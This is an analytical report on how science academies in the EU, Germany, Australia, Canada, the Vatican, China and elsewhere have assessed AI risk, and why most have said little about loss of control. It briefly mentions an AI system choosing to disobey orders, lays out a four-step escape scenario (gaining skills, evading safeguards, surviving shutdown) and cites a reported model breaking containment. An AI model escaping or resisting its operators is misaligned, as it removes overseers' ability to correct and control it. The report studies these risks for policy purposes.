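The G7 academies left AI out in 2026, but the BRICS science academies issued a statement on it. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Sustainable Development and Strengthening Global South Cooperation* (2026) presents AI as a way to tackle problems such as disease, climate change and water shortages. At the outset, it emphasises the risk that a few countries and firms hold most of the capability, which widens the digital divide. This is a reasonable first concern for governments that can't get access to frontier AI.

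The InterAcademy Partnership has mostly shared other groups' work on AI and seems to have issued no statement of its own. It publicised the 2024 statements in *G7 science academies urge action on AI, nuclear arms control* (2024) and expected them to inform discussions among leaders. The global activities listed in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) include science education, wildfire modelling and work against sexual harassment in academia, but no programme on AI.

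The US National Academy of Sciences hosts the S20 in 2026 and the S7 in 2027. Since the host leads the choice of topics, it will have more say than any other academy over whether the G7 academies return to the topic of human control and explain what a formal guarantee is.

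## European academies: advice to the EU and the work of the Leopoldina

The G7 academies pick their own subjects and seldom learn whether anyone used their work. Academies that advise the European Union answer questions from the European Commission, the EU's executive, so the effect of their advice is easier to trace. In April 2024 they told the Commission how it could help scientists use AI. Eighteen months later the Commission announced a research institute much like the one they had proposed. Their advice about dangerous uses of AI had less effect, and some of it never reached the Commission as a recommendation.

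### Who asks, who reviews and who recommends

The European Commission's Scientific Advice Mechanism has three parts, according to its *From questions to answers* (2019). SAPEA, a consortium of academy networks, reviews the evidence. The Group of Chief Scientific Advisors uses that review to make recommendations. A secretariat connects both groups with the Commission. The Commission's own staff write the scoping paper, which contains the question to be answered.

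SAPEA stands for Science Advice for Policy by European Academies. It has six member networks, which together represent about 120 academies, according to ALLEA's *Science Advice for Policy by European Academies*:

- ALLEA, the federation of academies of sciences and humanities
- Academia Europaea, whose members are individual scholars
- EASAC, which brings together national science academies
- Euro-CASE, for engineering academies
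- FEAM, for academies of medicine
- YASAS, for academies of younger researchers

EASAC is a recent addition. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists only the other five under the grant that covered the 2024 review.

The figure of 120 academies is the number in which SAPEA can look for experts, not the number that agreed to a text. Eight academies, including the Czech, Polish and Dutch academies, helped find members for the 2024 working group. Germany's national academy, the Leopoldina, and its academy of engineering, acatech, were not among the eight. A notice at the front of the review attributes the facts and opinions in it to the authors.

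The seven Chief Scientific Advisors don't represent academies either. According to the European Commission's *About the advisors*, they serve in a personal capacity, and an independent committee helps the Commission find them. In 2024 they included a professor of nanomaterials, a geographer, a historian of Christianity and a professor of biorobotics, whose field was the closest to AI. Their job is to weigh a review that specialists have already written, so they have less need to be specialists themselves.

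The Commission is much closer to this process than an American sponsor is to a National Academies study. The EU funds SAPEA, according to acatech's *We need A new European institute for AI in science*, and SAPEA describes the secretariat as a small team inside the Commission. While preparing their 2024 opinion, the advisers discussed the evidence and its relevance to policy with Commission officials, whereas a US sponsor sees the report only once it is finished. These discussions probably made the advice easier to use, but they also gave officials a chance to say which ideas they would find unwelcome. There is no sign that officials changed any of the European conclusions.

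### A question about going faster

In July 2023 Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, asked for advice on how the Commission could "accelerate a responsible uptake of AI in science" (SAPEA, *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU*, 2024). The aims were to boost innovation and prosperity, strengthen European science and help to solve Europe's problems.

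The wording assumes that scientists should adopt AI faster, and the word "responsible" is the main basis for discussing risk. The scoping paper then divided the question into four parts, on scientific productivity, the scientific process, education and careers, and policy. None mentions risk, though the first covers "challenges". In the passage of their opinion that sets out these questions, the threat the advisers called "major" was that Europe might fall behind its competitors.

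Six experts did the review between October 2023 and January 2024. They used rapid literature searches and workshops instead of a full systematic review to fit the timetable. Outside experts then reviewed the text. SAPEA defined "responsible" as consistent with the norms of science and the EU's basic values, including fundamental rights and sustainable development. It took its definition of scientific misconduct, which covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, from ALLEA's code of conduct.

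The working group also considered only the use of AI in research, leaving the wider effects on society to the EU's AI Act, which was then close to adoption. But the advisers point out in their own opinion that the act exempts AI systems used solely for research and innovation, and the foreword to the SAPEA review acknowledges that the act would not cover many of the problems of AI in science. For example, the act would not apply to a protein-design model that a university trains and uses only in its own laboratories, so advice on AI in science was one of the few ways the EU could expect to learn about the dangers of such a model.

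### What the review found about risk

SAPEA sorted its main findings on risk by how sure the experts were. They saw little uncertainty about several problems within science: advanced models are opaque, many perform badly because of poor training data, and academics have come to depend on models that companies own and keep secret. The Royal Society published largely the same concerns a month later.

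The experts placed misuse under "some uncertainty", in a single finding that covers manipulation and misinformation, biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, deepfakes and military AI. They added that researchers who develop AI know about these threats and monitor them to some extent, but lack guidelines.

A single rating for such different dangers doesn't help an official much. Voice-cloning scams were already happening in 2024, and investigators could count victims, whereas AI-assisted biological weapons were a forecast. The two risks required different evidence, and probably different levels of confidence.

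The evidence behind the finding is also uneven. On biology, the review warns that AI could inform the design of more virulent agents and urges governments and scientists to look for emerging risks before a global catastrophe. It covers this in two paragraphs and does not distinguish between designing a toxin and designing a virus, a distinction the US committee made a year later. On cybersecurity, it reports that ChatGPT users had created ransomware with "moderate success". A survey in which 70 percent of people doubted that they could recognise a cloned voice came from McAfee, which sells protection against voice-cloning scams.

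One heading in the policy chapter refers to "existential harms". The single paragraph below it covers the carbon footprint of training large models and the instability that AI weapons could cause. Both are serious, but the paragraph doesn't explain how either could threaten humanity's existence, and it doesn't mention loss of control.

They came nearer to that subject in the introduction. They wrote that recent developments hinted at AI becoming an active system with "awareness", and that some researchers were debating whether artificial general intelligence was on its way, though they thought it might still be out of immediate reach. They then moved on to video generation without asking what active systems would mean for the people in charge of them. Elsewhere they compared AI to the discovery of fire and insisted that this was no exaggeration, so it is harder to understand why they discussed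 the subject so briefly.

### How a monitoring institute shrank

SAPEA offers options, and the advisers decide which to recommend. One of SAPEA's options was a new EU institute for "AI for social protection", inspired partly by the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States were setting up. Its staff would look for vulnerabilities and misuse that threatened safety, security, democracy or sustainability. They would report regularly to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

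The institute would also propose policies, and SAPEA gave the example of restricting the publication of some AI research that bears on biosecurity so that only trusted researchers could see it. It would also support efforts to agree binding international limits on military AI. The proposed institute was the most useful idea in the review for anyone worried about frontier AI, and it went well beyond the review's question, since most of these threats arise outside science.

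The opinion that followed, the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors' *Successful and timely uptake of Artificial Intelligence in science in the EU* (2024), reduced the institute to an "EU node" that would monitor AI in research. Its examples of risks are irreproducible results, misuse in scholarly publishing, and companies unfairly appropriating scientific knowledge. For AI in general, the advisers pointed to the new AI Office.

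Another recommendation does mention biological weapons, and calls for tools to assess, monitor and report potential misuse. Its explanation is mostly about keeping ethics guidelines up to date, and ends with a warning against giving scientists more paperwork. It leaves unspecified who would build the tools or receive the reports. In that explanation, the advisers quote SAPEA's finding on misuse but leave out its "some uncertainty" label.

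There were decent reasons for the narrower version. Vestager had asked about science, and a second monitoring body might have duplicated the AI Office. SAPEA also admitted that it had not checked evaluations of whether its options would work. But an official who read only the opinion would not know that the academies' experts had proposed an institute to watch for threats to society.

The advisers were far more ambitious about computing power. They proposed a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS) to give publicly funded researchers access to supercomputers, cloud services, good data and expert help. They also proposed a new council to fund scientists in every field, particularly those who had hardly used AI. They supported their case with figures from the SAPEA review. Industry spent an estimated $340 billion on AI in 2021, compared with $1.2 billion from the Commission,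 and industry models were on average 29 times the size of academic ones.

This imbalance also matters for safety, because a public institute could in principle give university scientists the resources to study how large models fail. But the advisers mainly wanted it to help scientists in other fields use AI. The academies chose to publicise the call for an institute for AI in science, as the title of ALLEA's *We Need a New European Institute for AI in Science* shows.

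### What the Commission did with the advice

Nicole Grobert, the advisers' chair, was pleased to see their proposal "gaining traction" when Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced her priorities for a second term, European Interest reported. Gomez reports in *Towards a European Strategy for AI in science* that the EU's member governments adopted conclusions on AI in science on 23 May 2025. The Commission's plan followed on 8 October.

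The European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) centres on the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), a "virtual institute" that coordinates computing power, data, researchers and money across many sites. Its core will be networks of leading laboratories, each devoted to one scientific field or to advancing AI itself.

| SAPEA's option | What the advisers recommended | What the Commission announced |
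|---|---|---|
| A publicly funded centre for advanced AI research | A distributed institute, with a council to fund scientists who use AI | RAISE, a virtual institute, starting with a pilot |
| An institute to monitor threats to safety, security, democracy and sustainability | A node to monitor AI in research | A hub to monitor and evaluate AI models for strategic scientific research |
| Guidelines and good practice for AI in research | Regular updates to existing guidelines, and tools for reporting misuse | Regular updates to guidelines on generative AI |
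| Training and better careers for AI researchers | Training in all fields, and offers to attract and keep talent | Doctoral networks and mobility schemes |

A footnote in the strategy states that the mechanism's recommendations informed it. The footnote and the resemblance between EDIRAS and RAISE are better evidence of influence than anyone has produced for the G7 statements. The European Commission might still have acted without the advice. Others had already proposed a "CERN for AI", as the advisers noted, and the Commission also cites two major reports on the EU economy that called for more use of AI. The choice of a distributed institute over a single site is the detail that most suggests the advisers' influence.

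The advice concentrated on scientists who use AI, but RAISE is also meant to make AI more capable and will include a network of frontier AI laboratories. The Commission has separately committed €70 million to large models that handle several kinds of data, partly to help frontier AI emerge in Europe. Advice requested on responsible uptake therefore contributed to a programme that also pays for more powerful systems.

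The Commission wants these systems to be safe, explainable and in line with human rights. Its planned measures include ethics guidance, an opinion from its ethics advisers, and the monitoring hub, which its Joint Research Centre will run. The hub may assess what scientific models can do and how people evaluate them, so it could eventually notice a model with dangerous abilities in biology. However, when the Commission explains why scientists need guidelines on generative AI, it singles out unverified text, invented citations and plagiarism.

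The Commission launched the RAISE pilot in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025 with €107 million, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe’*. It also plans to spend up to €600 million on giving scientists and start-ups access to very large computing centres. Together, these sums are less than 1 percent of what industry spent on AI in 2021, so they will not close the gap that led the academies to propose an institute. In June 2026 RAISE was still in its pilot phase, and applications to join its academic advisory board were open until September, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026).

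### The Leopoldina and security-relevant research

In the same month that SAPEA published its review, the Leopoldina and France's Académie des sciences signed the G7 statement that mentioned risks to human control. So European academies were willing to sign such a warning in spring 2024, but the Commission had asked SAPEA about something else.

The Leopoldina's work on security-relevant research relates to SAPEA's suggestion that scientists should sometimes hold back what they publish. Security-relevant research is legitimate research whose results somebody could misuse to do serious harm, such as an experiment that makes a virus spread more easily. In 2014 the Leopoldina and the German Research Foundation, Germany's main public research funder, issued joint recommendations for handling such research, which they updated in 2022.

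The recommendations put most of the responsibility on researchers, who should consider how others might misuse their work, reduce the danger where they can and, as a last resort, delay or drop a project. Universities and institutes should have ethics committees to advise on difficult cases, and a joint committee of the two organisations supports these local committees. The recommendations represent the position of both organisations. The Leopoldina also publishes discussion papers, which give only the views of their named authors.

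This approach transfers quite well to AI in biology. A laboratory that has trained a model on the genomes of dangerous viruses could ask its committee whether to publish the model, restrict it to certain users or keep it private. SAPEA's complaint that AI researchers lacked guidelines would apply less where such a committee existed and knew something about AI. But the approach relies on scientists to recognise a danger and raise it, and a university committee has no say over what a company releases.

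### AI as a help in emergencies

In its next request to the academies on AI, the Commission asked about risk directly. Its Emergency Response Coordination Centre, which organises European help after disasters, asked about the characteristics, opportunities and risks of AI in preparing for and responding to crises, and how to reduce the risks. Eight experts answered in SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), which took them less than six months instead of the usual 9 to 12.

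They found that AI does well at standardised tasks with plenty of data, such as forecasting floods or assessing damage from satellite images. It is poorly suited to new situations, places without suitable training data and decisions that involve moral choices. A system that predicts floods well in one river basin may fail in another because the water behaves differently or there are fewer sensors. This operational domain problem is awkward for crisis managers because they tend to have the least data on the disasters they are least prepared for.

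The experts also warned against overconfidence in AI and wanted people to keep meaningful control. They offered principles for choosing a tool and did not assess individual products, because a list of products would soon be out of date. The review should therefore stay current longer than most academy work on AI, but a crisis centre choosing between products still has to test them itself.

*Framing the risks and opportunities of AI uses in crisis management* (Ellemers, Izdebski and colleagues, 2025) is the advisers' six-page response. According to Academia Europaea's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management*, the advisers recommended a formal assessment of the risks of AI tools for crisis management, covering cybersecurity, resilience and Europe's dependence on others. The assessment should compare AI with other ways of doing the same job. They also recommended an inventory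 of the tools. Nobody had yet made a comprehensive assessment of the risks of using AI for crisis management in the EU, according to PreventionWeb's *Artificial intelligence in emergency and crisis management*.

The question put to the academies limited this advice too. It treats AI as a tool for crisis managers, not as a possible cause of a crisis. The same coordination centre might have to respond if AI agents broke into several hospitals' networks at once, but it had not asked the academies how likely that was or how to prepare for it.

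### Who warns the EU about frontier models

The EU has assigned a different group of scientists to monitor the most capable models. The AI Act created a Scientific Panel of up to 60 independent experts, whose members took up their appointments on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, but its description follows the text of the law. The panel mainly helps the AI Office enforce the rules on general-purpose models and can formally alert the office to a possible systemic risk at EU level.

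This division of labour may help explain why the Commission has asked the academies about AI in research and in emergencies such as floods. The panel also has a practical advantage for the task because it has the power to request information, while SAPEA's experts had to rely mostly on published literature.

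## Academy assessments in Australia, Canada and other Commonwealth countries

Australia and Canada each have several academies and a separate council that answers policy questions on behalf of all of them. Neither council seems to have devoted a report to loss of control. Between them, though, they discussed dependence on AI built in other countries and Indigenous peoples' rights over data about them, two issues that the US and British academies mostly left out.

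### Australia's horizon scan

Australia's National Science and Technology Council, which advises the government, commissioned ACOLA's *The effective and ethical development of artificial intelligence* (2019), a 233-page report in a horizon scanning series. In The New Daily's *Artificial Intelligence has mind-boggling potential, but the global risks are profound* (2019), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who co-chaired the report's working group, described horizon scanning as a way for decision-makers to look at the challenges and opportunities that new technologies will bring.

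ACOLA's assignment was to examine how AI might transform different parts of the economy, what ethical, legal and social frameworks AI would need, and what education, skills and infrastructure would keep Australia's AI industry competitive. The first part explicitly covered risks, unlike the European Commission's later question about AI in science.

Six of the working group's seven members were fellows of an Australian academy, according to a University of Oxford list. That is a much higher share than in the Royal Society's 2017 group.

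ACOLA found that AI presented major opportunities but also "potentially significant global risks". The New Daily said more bluntly that misuse would have disastrous consequences. ACOLA's report came out more than three years before ChatGPT, so it is of little use for judging today's frontier models.

*ACOLA*, a page from New Zealand's academy, Royal Society Te Apārangi, records that the academy and other New Zealand experts gave input to this work. A small academy can get a long report with few resources by joining a neighbour's study, but the neighbour's government chooses the question.

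### A rapid report after ChatGPT

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the Australian government wanted a quick report on language models and on multimodal models, which also handle material such as images and sound. ATSE's *Generative AI* (2023), a page from Australia's academy of technology and engineering, presented the report on 1 June 2023. The academies had at most about six months to write it.

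In *Generative AI*, Bell, Thomas and colleagues examined what opportunities and risks the models would bring over the next two, five and ten years, and what strategies other advanced economies had adopted since ChatGPT's launch. The report had four lead authors, 24 expert contributors and seven peer reviewers.

The risks ATSE lists are the effects of widespread adoption, doubts about whether Australia's plans and laws were adequate, growing geopolitical competition, and AI rules that differ from place to place. The last two are natural concerns for a country that buys most of its AI from abroad. For example, if an Australian hospital built its records system on an American model and the developer then changed the model to satisfy a European regulator, the hospital would have to accept a change in which Australia had no say.

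The academies saved time but kept outside review, with seven reviewers, more than the Royal Society used for its 2017 report. They gave up the chance to wait for better evidence, since few researchers could have finished a careful study of a product only months old. The lack of evidence matters a lot for the first question but hardly at all for the second, because governments publish their strategies. Models improved enormously even within the two-year period, and reviewers had nothing against which to check a ten-year forecast running to 2033.

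### How Canada's council chooses a panel

The Royal Society of Canada and the country's academies of engineering and health sciences founded the Council of Canadian Academies to assess evidence for governments and other sponsors. According to the Council's *Process*, a Scientific Advisory Committee guides the selection of each panel, and the board approves it. Panels work in private. The Council's description mentions no public comment on proposed members and no open evidence sessions. US law requires both for most National Academies committees that advise agencies.

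The Council of Canadian Academies had a 12-member board when ISED, the federal department that funds much of its work, reviewed it in *Evaluation of the Council of Canadian Academies* (2018). The academies appointed six directors, those six chose two from the general public, and the minister proposed the other four. Sponsors had no influence over how a panel did its work and couldn't see a report until it was complete. Still, because the Canadian government proposes a third of the board, it has a closer connection to the choice of experts than American officials do.

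Panellists are volunteers, and each spent an average of 24 days on an assessment. The Council checked the research and social media profiles of candidates for chair to see whether they could produce an objective report. It had also begun to appoint co-chairs where a subject had two well-established positions. That would suit a panel on loss of control, which could have one chair who takes the risk seriously and another who doubts it.

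### Why the Council does not recommend policy

The Council's founders modelled it on the US National Academies but decided it would not make policy recommendations. Its panels describe what scientists know and don't know about a question, and how this is relevant to policy.

Canada's earlier experience helps explain the choice. Papadopoulos recounts in *History of the Creation of the Council of Canadian Academies* that an earlier body, the Science Council of Canada, ended most of its major studies with recommendations. It addressed them to several audiences at once, which weakened their effect, and it consulted so widely that its reports were often out of date on release. The government stopped funding it in 1993. Eliot Phillipson, who helped plan the new council, made a different argument when he discussed the health academy's role. He believed that giving advice and advocating policies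 would "undermine the integrity of the assessment function".

ISED found it hard to measure what the Council's reports achieve, partly because the reports contain no recommendations to track. It did find some influence, for example on Ontario's rules for police stun guns and Nova Scotia's decisions about fracking.

I think the rule is more useful for AI risk than it first seems. People who disagree strongly about whether to pause AI development might still agree on what the experiments show, and a panel that doesn't have to settle the policy can publish those findings. The danger is that the report could list many problems that no official feels responsible for.

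### AI in Canadian laboratories

The National Research Council of Canada and four other research bodies asked the Council of Canadian Academies what legal, ethical, social and policy challenges would arise when scientists and engineers used AI for design and discovery. The council responded with *Leaps and Boundaries* (2022). The nine panel members met online five times over eight months. Seven outside reviewers commented on the draft, and a monitor checked that the panel had considered their comments fully and fairly.

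| | ACOLA, 2019 | Council of Canadian Academies, 2022 | ACOLA, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI across the economy and society | AI in science and engineering | Generative AI |
| Authors | Working group of seven | Panel of nine | Four lead authors, with 24 contributors |
| Timing | Three years before ChatGPT | Six months before ChatGPT | Within about six months after ChatGPT |

The panel was short of evidence because most of the papers in its literature search concerned either the technical side of AI or its general effects on society. It therefore relied heavily on government documents and reports from non-profit organisations. It singled out the Royal Society's 2017 report as seminal, so the two academies' conclusions are not entirely independent.

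One panel member, Julien Billot, was chief executive of Scale AI, a Canadian industry group unrelated to the American data company of the same name. The report contains a favourable box about Scale AI's training programmes. The list of members gives his job, but the box doesn't mention that he sat on the panel. Nothing suggests that he wrote the box, but disclosing the connection there would have been better practice.

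The panel's findings overlap with those of the Royal Society and SAPEA on opaque models, secret code and unreliable results, but it spent more time on legal problems. Patents and copyright assume a human inventor or author, and it is unclear who is liable when an AI system's prediction causes harm. The panel came close to making a recommendation when it wrote that "regulatory reform will be necessary" to give scientists and engineers some certainty, but it did not address this to anyone in particular.

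It reviewed experiments on trust. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make small mistakes, even when they could see that it reliably beat humans. Watching a person make large mistakes did not consistently have the same effect. Lopez and colleagues (2019) found a bias in the other direction. People rated sketches of boats as more functional when the sketches were labelled as designed by a computer. In both studies the AI outperformed the people, so trusting it was the right choice. The US committee on human-AI teams, by contrast, had reviewed cases where people followed a machine's wrong advice.

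The panel was bolder about more capable AI than most academy groups. It thought AI would eventually play at least as large a role as humans in scientific discovery, and that the only question was "how quickly?" It described systems that might carry out every step of research on their own, though it judged this to be far beyond the AI of the day. The panel was right about the direction, and scientists have since used AI to design working viruses. But it did not ask how people would keep control of such systems. The report also contains little on misuse, because a full account of AI in security was outside its scope and the panel found little research on cybersecurity for scientific AI.

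### Who controls Indigenous data

The Canadian panel devoted a section to Indigenous communities. Canada often doesn't break down its health data by group, which hides differences in how well the health system serves Indigenous patients. Surveys of small communities also give unreliable figures because the samples are small.

An invented example shows why this matters for AI. Suppose 5 percent of a hospital's patients are Indigenous, and a diagnostic model is right for 95 percent of other patients but only 70 percent of Indigenous ones. Its overall accuracy is:

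0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 70% ≈ 93.8%.

A hospital that sees only this figure will think the model works well. To find the problem, it has to record which patients are Indigenous and calculate the model's results for them separately.

Many communities have reason to be wary of handing over more data. The movement for Indigenous data sovereignty holds that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern how others collect, own and use data about them. Its supporters back the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). The Canadian panel presented these as a complement to the better-known FAIR principles, which say data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable.

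The Royal Society wanted AI research to follow open-science principles so that other teams could check it, but a community with authority over its health records may refuse to let anyone publish them. To allow checking without publication, the community could keep the records on its own computers and let approved researchers run their tests there. A laboratory with dangerous viral sequences could use a similar arrangement.

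The United States has a similar movement and has had an Indigenous Data Sovereignty Network since 2016. The main US academy studies of AI risk dealt with aircraft, pathogens and computer networks, so Indigenous data sovereignty hardly came up.

### The Royal Society of Canada

The Royal Society of Canada led the G7 academies in 2025, but it seems not to have published its own assessment of AI risk. Money may be part of the reason. The Society ran expert panels itself between 1995 and 2004, and treating each one as a separate contract put a heavy burden on its staff. The federal government then gave the new council C$30 million. According to Papadopoulos, the government insisted on a clause barring the council from contracting assessments out to its founding academies, and the engineering and health academies nearly refused to sign.

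The Royal Society of Canada has mostly held meetings about AI, which let its members hear warnings without the Society having to decide whether it agrees. In February 2024 it brought 40 researchers from Canada and Britain to Ottawa, where Yoshua Bengio was one of the speakers, according to the Society's report. Bengio was also its choice of keynote speaker for a symposium in Montréal on 12 November 2025. In the programme, the Royal Society of Canada (2025) noted that AI safety had moved to the forefront of policy debates and asked how scientists could help make AI safe "without choking its potential benefits". The description of another session mentioned the quest for artificial general intelligence but focused on how AI would reorganise science.

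That month the Society also announced a task force on threats to independent, evidence-based knowledge, which plans to publish a summary report by spring 2027. The Royal Society of Canada lists four questions for the task force, none of which mentions AI, though AI-generated misinformation would fit easily under the first.

### Dependence on models built abroad

The Canadian panel worried that the high cost of computing would widen the gap between researchers who have access to AI and those who don't, and that a few organisations might monopolise scientific knowledge. British and European academies had similar worries about companies. Smaller countries face an added difficulty because many of the companies, and many of the rules they follow, are foreign. The panel expected that regulation elsewhere could push Canada to adapt its laws to avoid disrupting trade.

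Open models might reduce this dependence, because nobody abroad can switch off a model that a university has already downloaded. Participants at the Montréal symposium discussed whether universities need open models to remain relevant in AI research. But the same models are available to anyone who wants to misuse them.

In their 2026 statement, the academies of the BRICS countries, which include South Africa and India, also stressed that AI is concentrated in a few countries and firms.

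Canada's government has since made independence a central aim. ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* promises to strengthen the country's sovereignty and build alliances with like-minded countries. It drew on more than 11,000 public submissions and a 28-member expert task force, which worked in a "30-day national sprint", according to the Canada Foundation for Innovation's *Canada’s AI Strategy Task Force*. The Council could not have run a full assessment in that time.

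Dependence also limits what a government can do about loss of control. Canada can regulate how its hospitals use an American model, but it can't easily inspect the developer's training runs or delay a release in California. It could still prepare for a warning from abroad, for example by finding out whether hospitals and power companies could keep working if they had to disconnect a model within a day. An academy could help find out, but nobody had asked ACOLA or the Council to study this for any of these three reports.

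## Why academies have said little about catastrophic and loss-of-control risk

Like the Australian and Canadian councils, most academy bodies have written about AI at length but given loss of control a few lines or none. None of the main academy documents from 2017 to 2026 assesses the evidence on whether people could lose control of AI. Two US documents do assess the evidence on misuse, which could also be catastrophic.

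The National Academies' own account of their AI safety work does not mention loss of control. Ten days before it appeared, on 14 September 2026, PBS News' *What to know about recent dire AI predictions and calls for safeguards* (2026) reported that warnings from inside the industry had revived the debate over whether AI could escape human control. Kearney began the academies' account by noting that worries about the newest models were dominating headlines, then highlighted work on research norms, jobs, biotechnology and cybersecurity. Neil Shubin, president of the National Academy of Sciences, told him that the academies were always looking for ways to explore how AI could be "pursued and applied safely and for the benefit of all".

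In the table, "excludes" covers both a stated limit on scope and plain silence.

| Document | Treatment | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Society, *Machine Learning*, 2017 | Mentions | A short passage on keeping systems under their rightful user's control |
| S7 statement, 2019 | Mentions | Autonomous weapons and arms races, but not loss of control |
| National Academies, *Human-AI Teaming*, 2022 | Mentions | An AI system that chooses to disobey orders |
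| Council of Canadian Academies, *Leaps and Boundaries*, 2022 | Excludes | AI that does research alone, but not how people would control it |
| SAPEA, on AI in science, 2024 | Mentions | Biological weapons, and "existential harms" from energy use and AI weapons |
| Royal Society, *Science in the Age of AI*, 2024 | Excludes | Artificial general intelligence is outside its scope |
| S7 statement, 2024 | Mentions | A sentence on greater risks to human control |
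| S20 statement, 2024 | Mentions | Oversight of AI that could operate beyond human control |
| National Academies, on safety-critical systems, 2025 | Excludes | Box S-1 limits "safety" to physical harm |
| National Academies, on AI in the life sciences, 2025 | Assesses misuse only | Whether AI tools could design a pandemic virus |
| SAPEA, on crisis management, 2025 | Excludes | AI only as a tool for crisis managers |
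| US-UK forum summary, 2025 | Mentions | A speaker's correction of exaggerated hopes for general AI |
| National Academies, on cybersecurity, 2026 | Assesses misuse only | Whether AI favours attackers or defenders |
| Kearney, 2026 | Excludes | Research norms, jobs, biotechnology and cybersecurity |

### Possible exceptions in the Vatican and China

The Pontifical Academy of Sciences, whose members the Pope appoints, held a workshop on the power and limitations of AI in 2016 and another event on AI in 2019, according to *Science for Sustainability and Wellbeing in the Anthropocene* (2024), the academy's programme for a plenary meeting on AI and humanity's effects on the planet. Pope Francis told that meeting that the academy's members had been among the first to identify those effects, according to the Vatican (2024). The academy seems not to have published a similar early warning about AI.

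Two other items are easy to mistake for academy statements. Two departments of the Church's administration, not the academy, issued the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a long note comparing artificial and human intelligence. The other item is a guest's speech at a forum in the academy's headquarters. The physicist Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, urged the Church to call for a pause in developing artificial general intelligence, according to the Diocese of Scranton. He compared it to human cloning, which the Church had opposed and which he said was now illegal everywhere.

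China has produced stronger warnings, but its academies did not issue them as institutions. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* lists Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences among its contributors, along with staff of Alibaba Cloud. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*, Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led the report, which covers loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence and risks to "even human survival". China's lead AI regulator organises the conference, so the report is closer to government work than to an academy study.

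Zeng also told the UN Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term, as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns against building superintelligence, so it had a reason to look for such quotations. The Chinese Academy of Sciences also runs research institutes, so its name beside a scientist's may only identify an employer. Wu Hequan, by contrast, is an elected member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. He discussed the risks of AI agents in a China Daily interview, *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), but he was giving his own opinion.

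Concern in China began with a few scientists in the late 2010s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Some of the country's leading AI figures later helped set up the China AI Safety and Development Association. They may have found this easier than persuading an existing organisation to take up the issue.

### Did nobody ask the question?

A US committee can't go beyond its statement of task, and sponsors may not have asked about loss of control. The Air Force's study, for example, was about human-AI teams, and the European Commission's request was about AI in science.

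The study of safety-critical systems is strong evidence against the idea that academies have said little about these risks because funders aren't interested. Its funder was concerned about advanced AI, but the committee still set aside the wider subject of AI safety. The biology committee also read its question narrowly, leaving out general-purpose models.

The sponsor's question is only part of the explanation, because committees also choose how to interpret it. A committee of engineers or biologists tends to focus on the parts it can answer well. This usually makes the report better, but it also means that a study funded to examine advanced AI can end up covering cars and robots instead.

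Some academies didn't need a sponsor. The Royal Society chose its own subject in 2015, and the G7 academies choose theirs every year. The US National Academies can also start studies themselves. In August 2025, soon after the government proposed withdrawing its official finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, they announced a quick, self-funded study of the evidence, which they published in September.

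### Academies have assessed hazards with little evidence before

Reviewers at the National Academies check whether the evidence supports a committee's conclusions. There is little direct evidence about loss of control, because no AI system has permanently escaped its operators' control and caused a catastrophe. But the review rules let a committee rely on its collective judgment if it states that it is doing so, and academy committees have dealt with unprecedented hazards before.

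In 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, including experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The committee acknowledged that it was concerned about potential rather than demonstrated risk, since hardly any experimental data existed. The next year, a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with safety rules.

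The academies' study of nuclear winter, *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985), examined an event nobody could test. The committee modeled how smoke and dust from burning cities would block sunlight. It found a "clear possibility" of severe effects across much of the northern temperate zone and explained how uncertain its estimates were.

Neither case matches AI exactly. In 1974 the scientists could name the experiments that worried them, and the people doing those experiments could stop. The 1985 committee could use well-tested physics and observations of volcanic eruptions and large fires. Loss of control has no comparable accepted model, and experts disagree about which current observations are relevant.

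A committee could still copy the 1985 method of breaking a scenario into steps. Suppose it identified four: an AI system gains the skills to escape, tries to use them, gets past its operators' safeguards, and then survives attempts to shut it down. If the committee judged that each step had a 10 to 50 percent chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance of the whole sequence would be between

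0.1⁴ = 0.01% and 0.5⁴ = 6.25%.

The top of this range is 625 times the bottom, so the estimate would be nearly useless for deciding how much to spend on prevention. The committee could still identify the step with the weakest evidence and describe an experiment that would narrow that step's range.

Academies also have more to examine than they did a few years ago. In July 2026, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* referred to news that an OpenAI model had broken containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. A committee could investigate how the model got out, what it did next and which safeguards failed, although a single incident is not a catastrophe and doesn't show that people would fail to regain control.

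### Agreement makes statements vaguer

A text that many people must approve tends to contain what all of them already accept. The two joint statements of 2024 fit this explanation well. The G7 text, which every signatory had to approve, is vaguer about human control than the S20 chair's summary, whose views members did not necessarily share. But this is only one pair of documents, and the S20's Brazilian hosts may have cared more about the subject.

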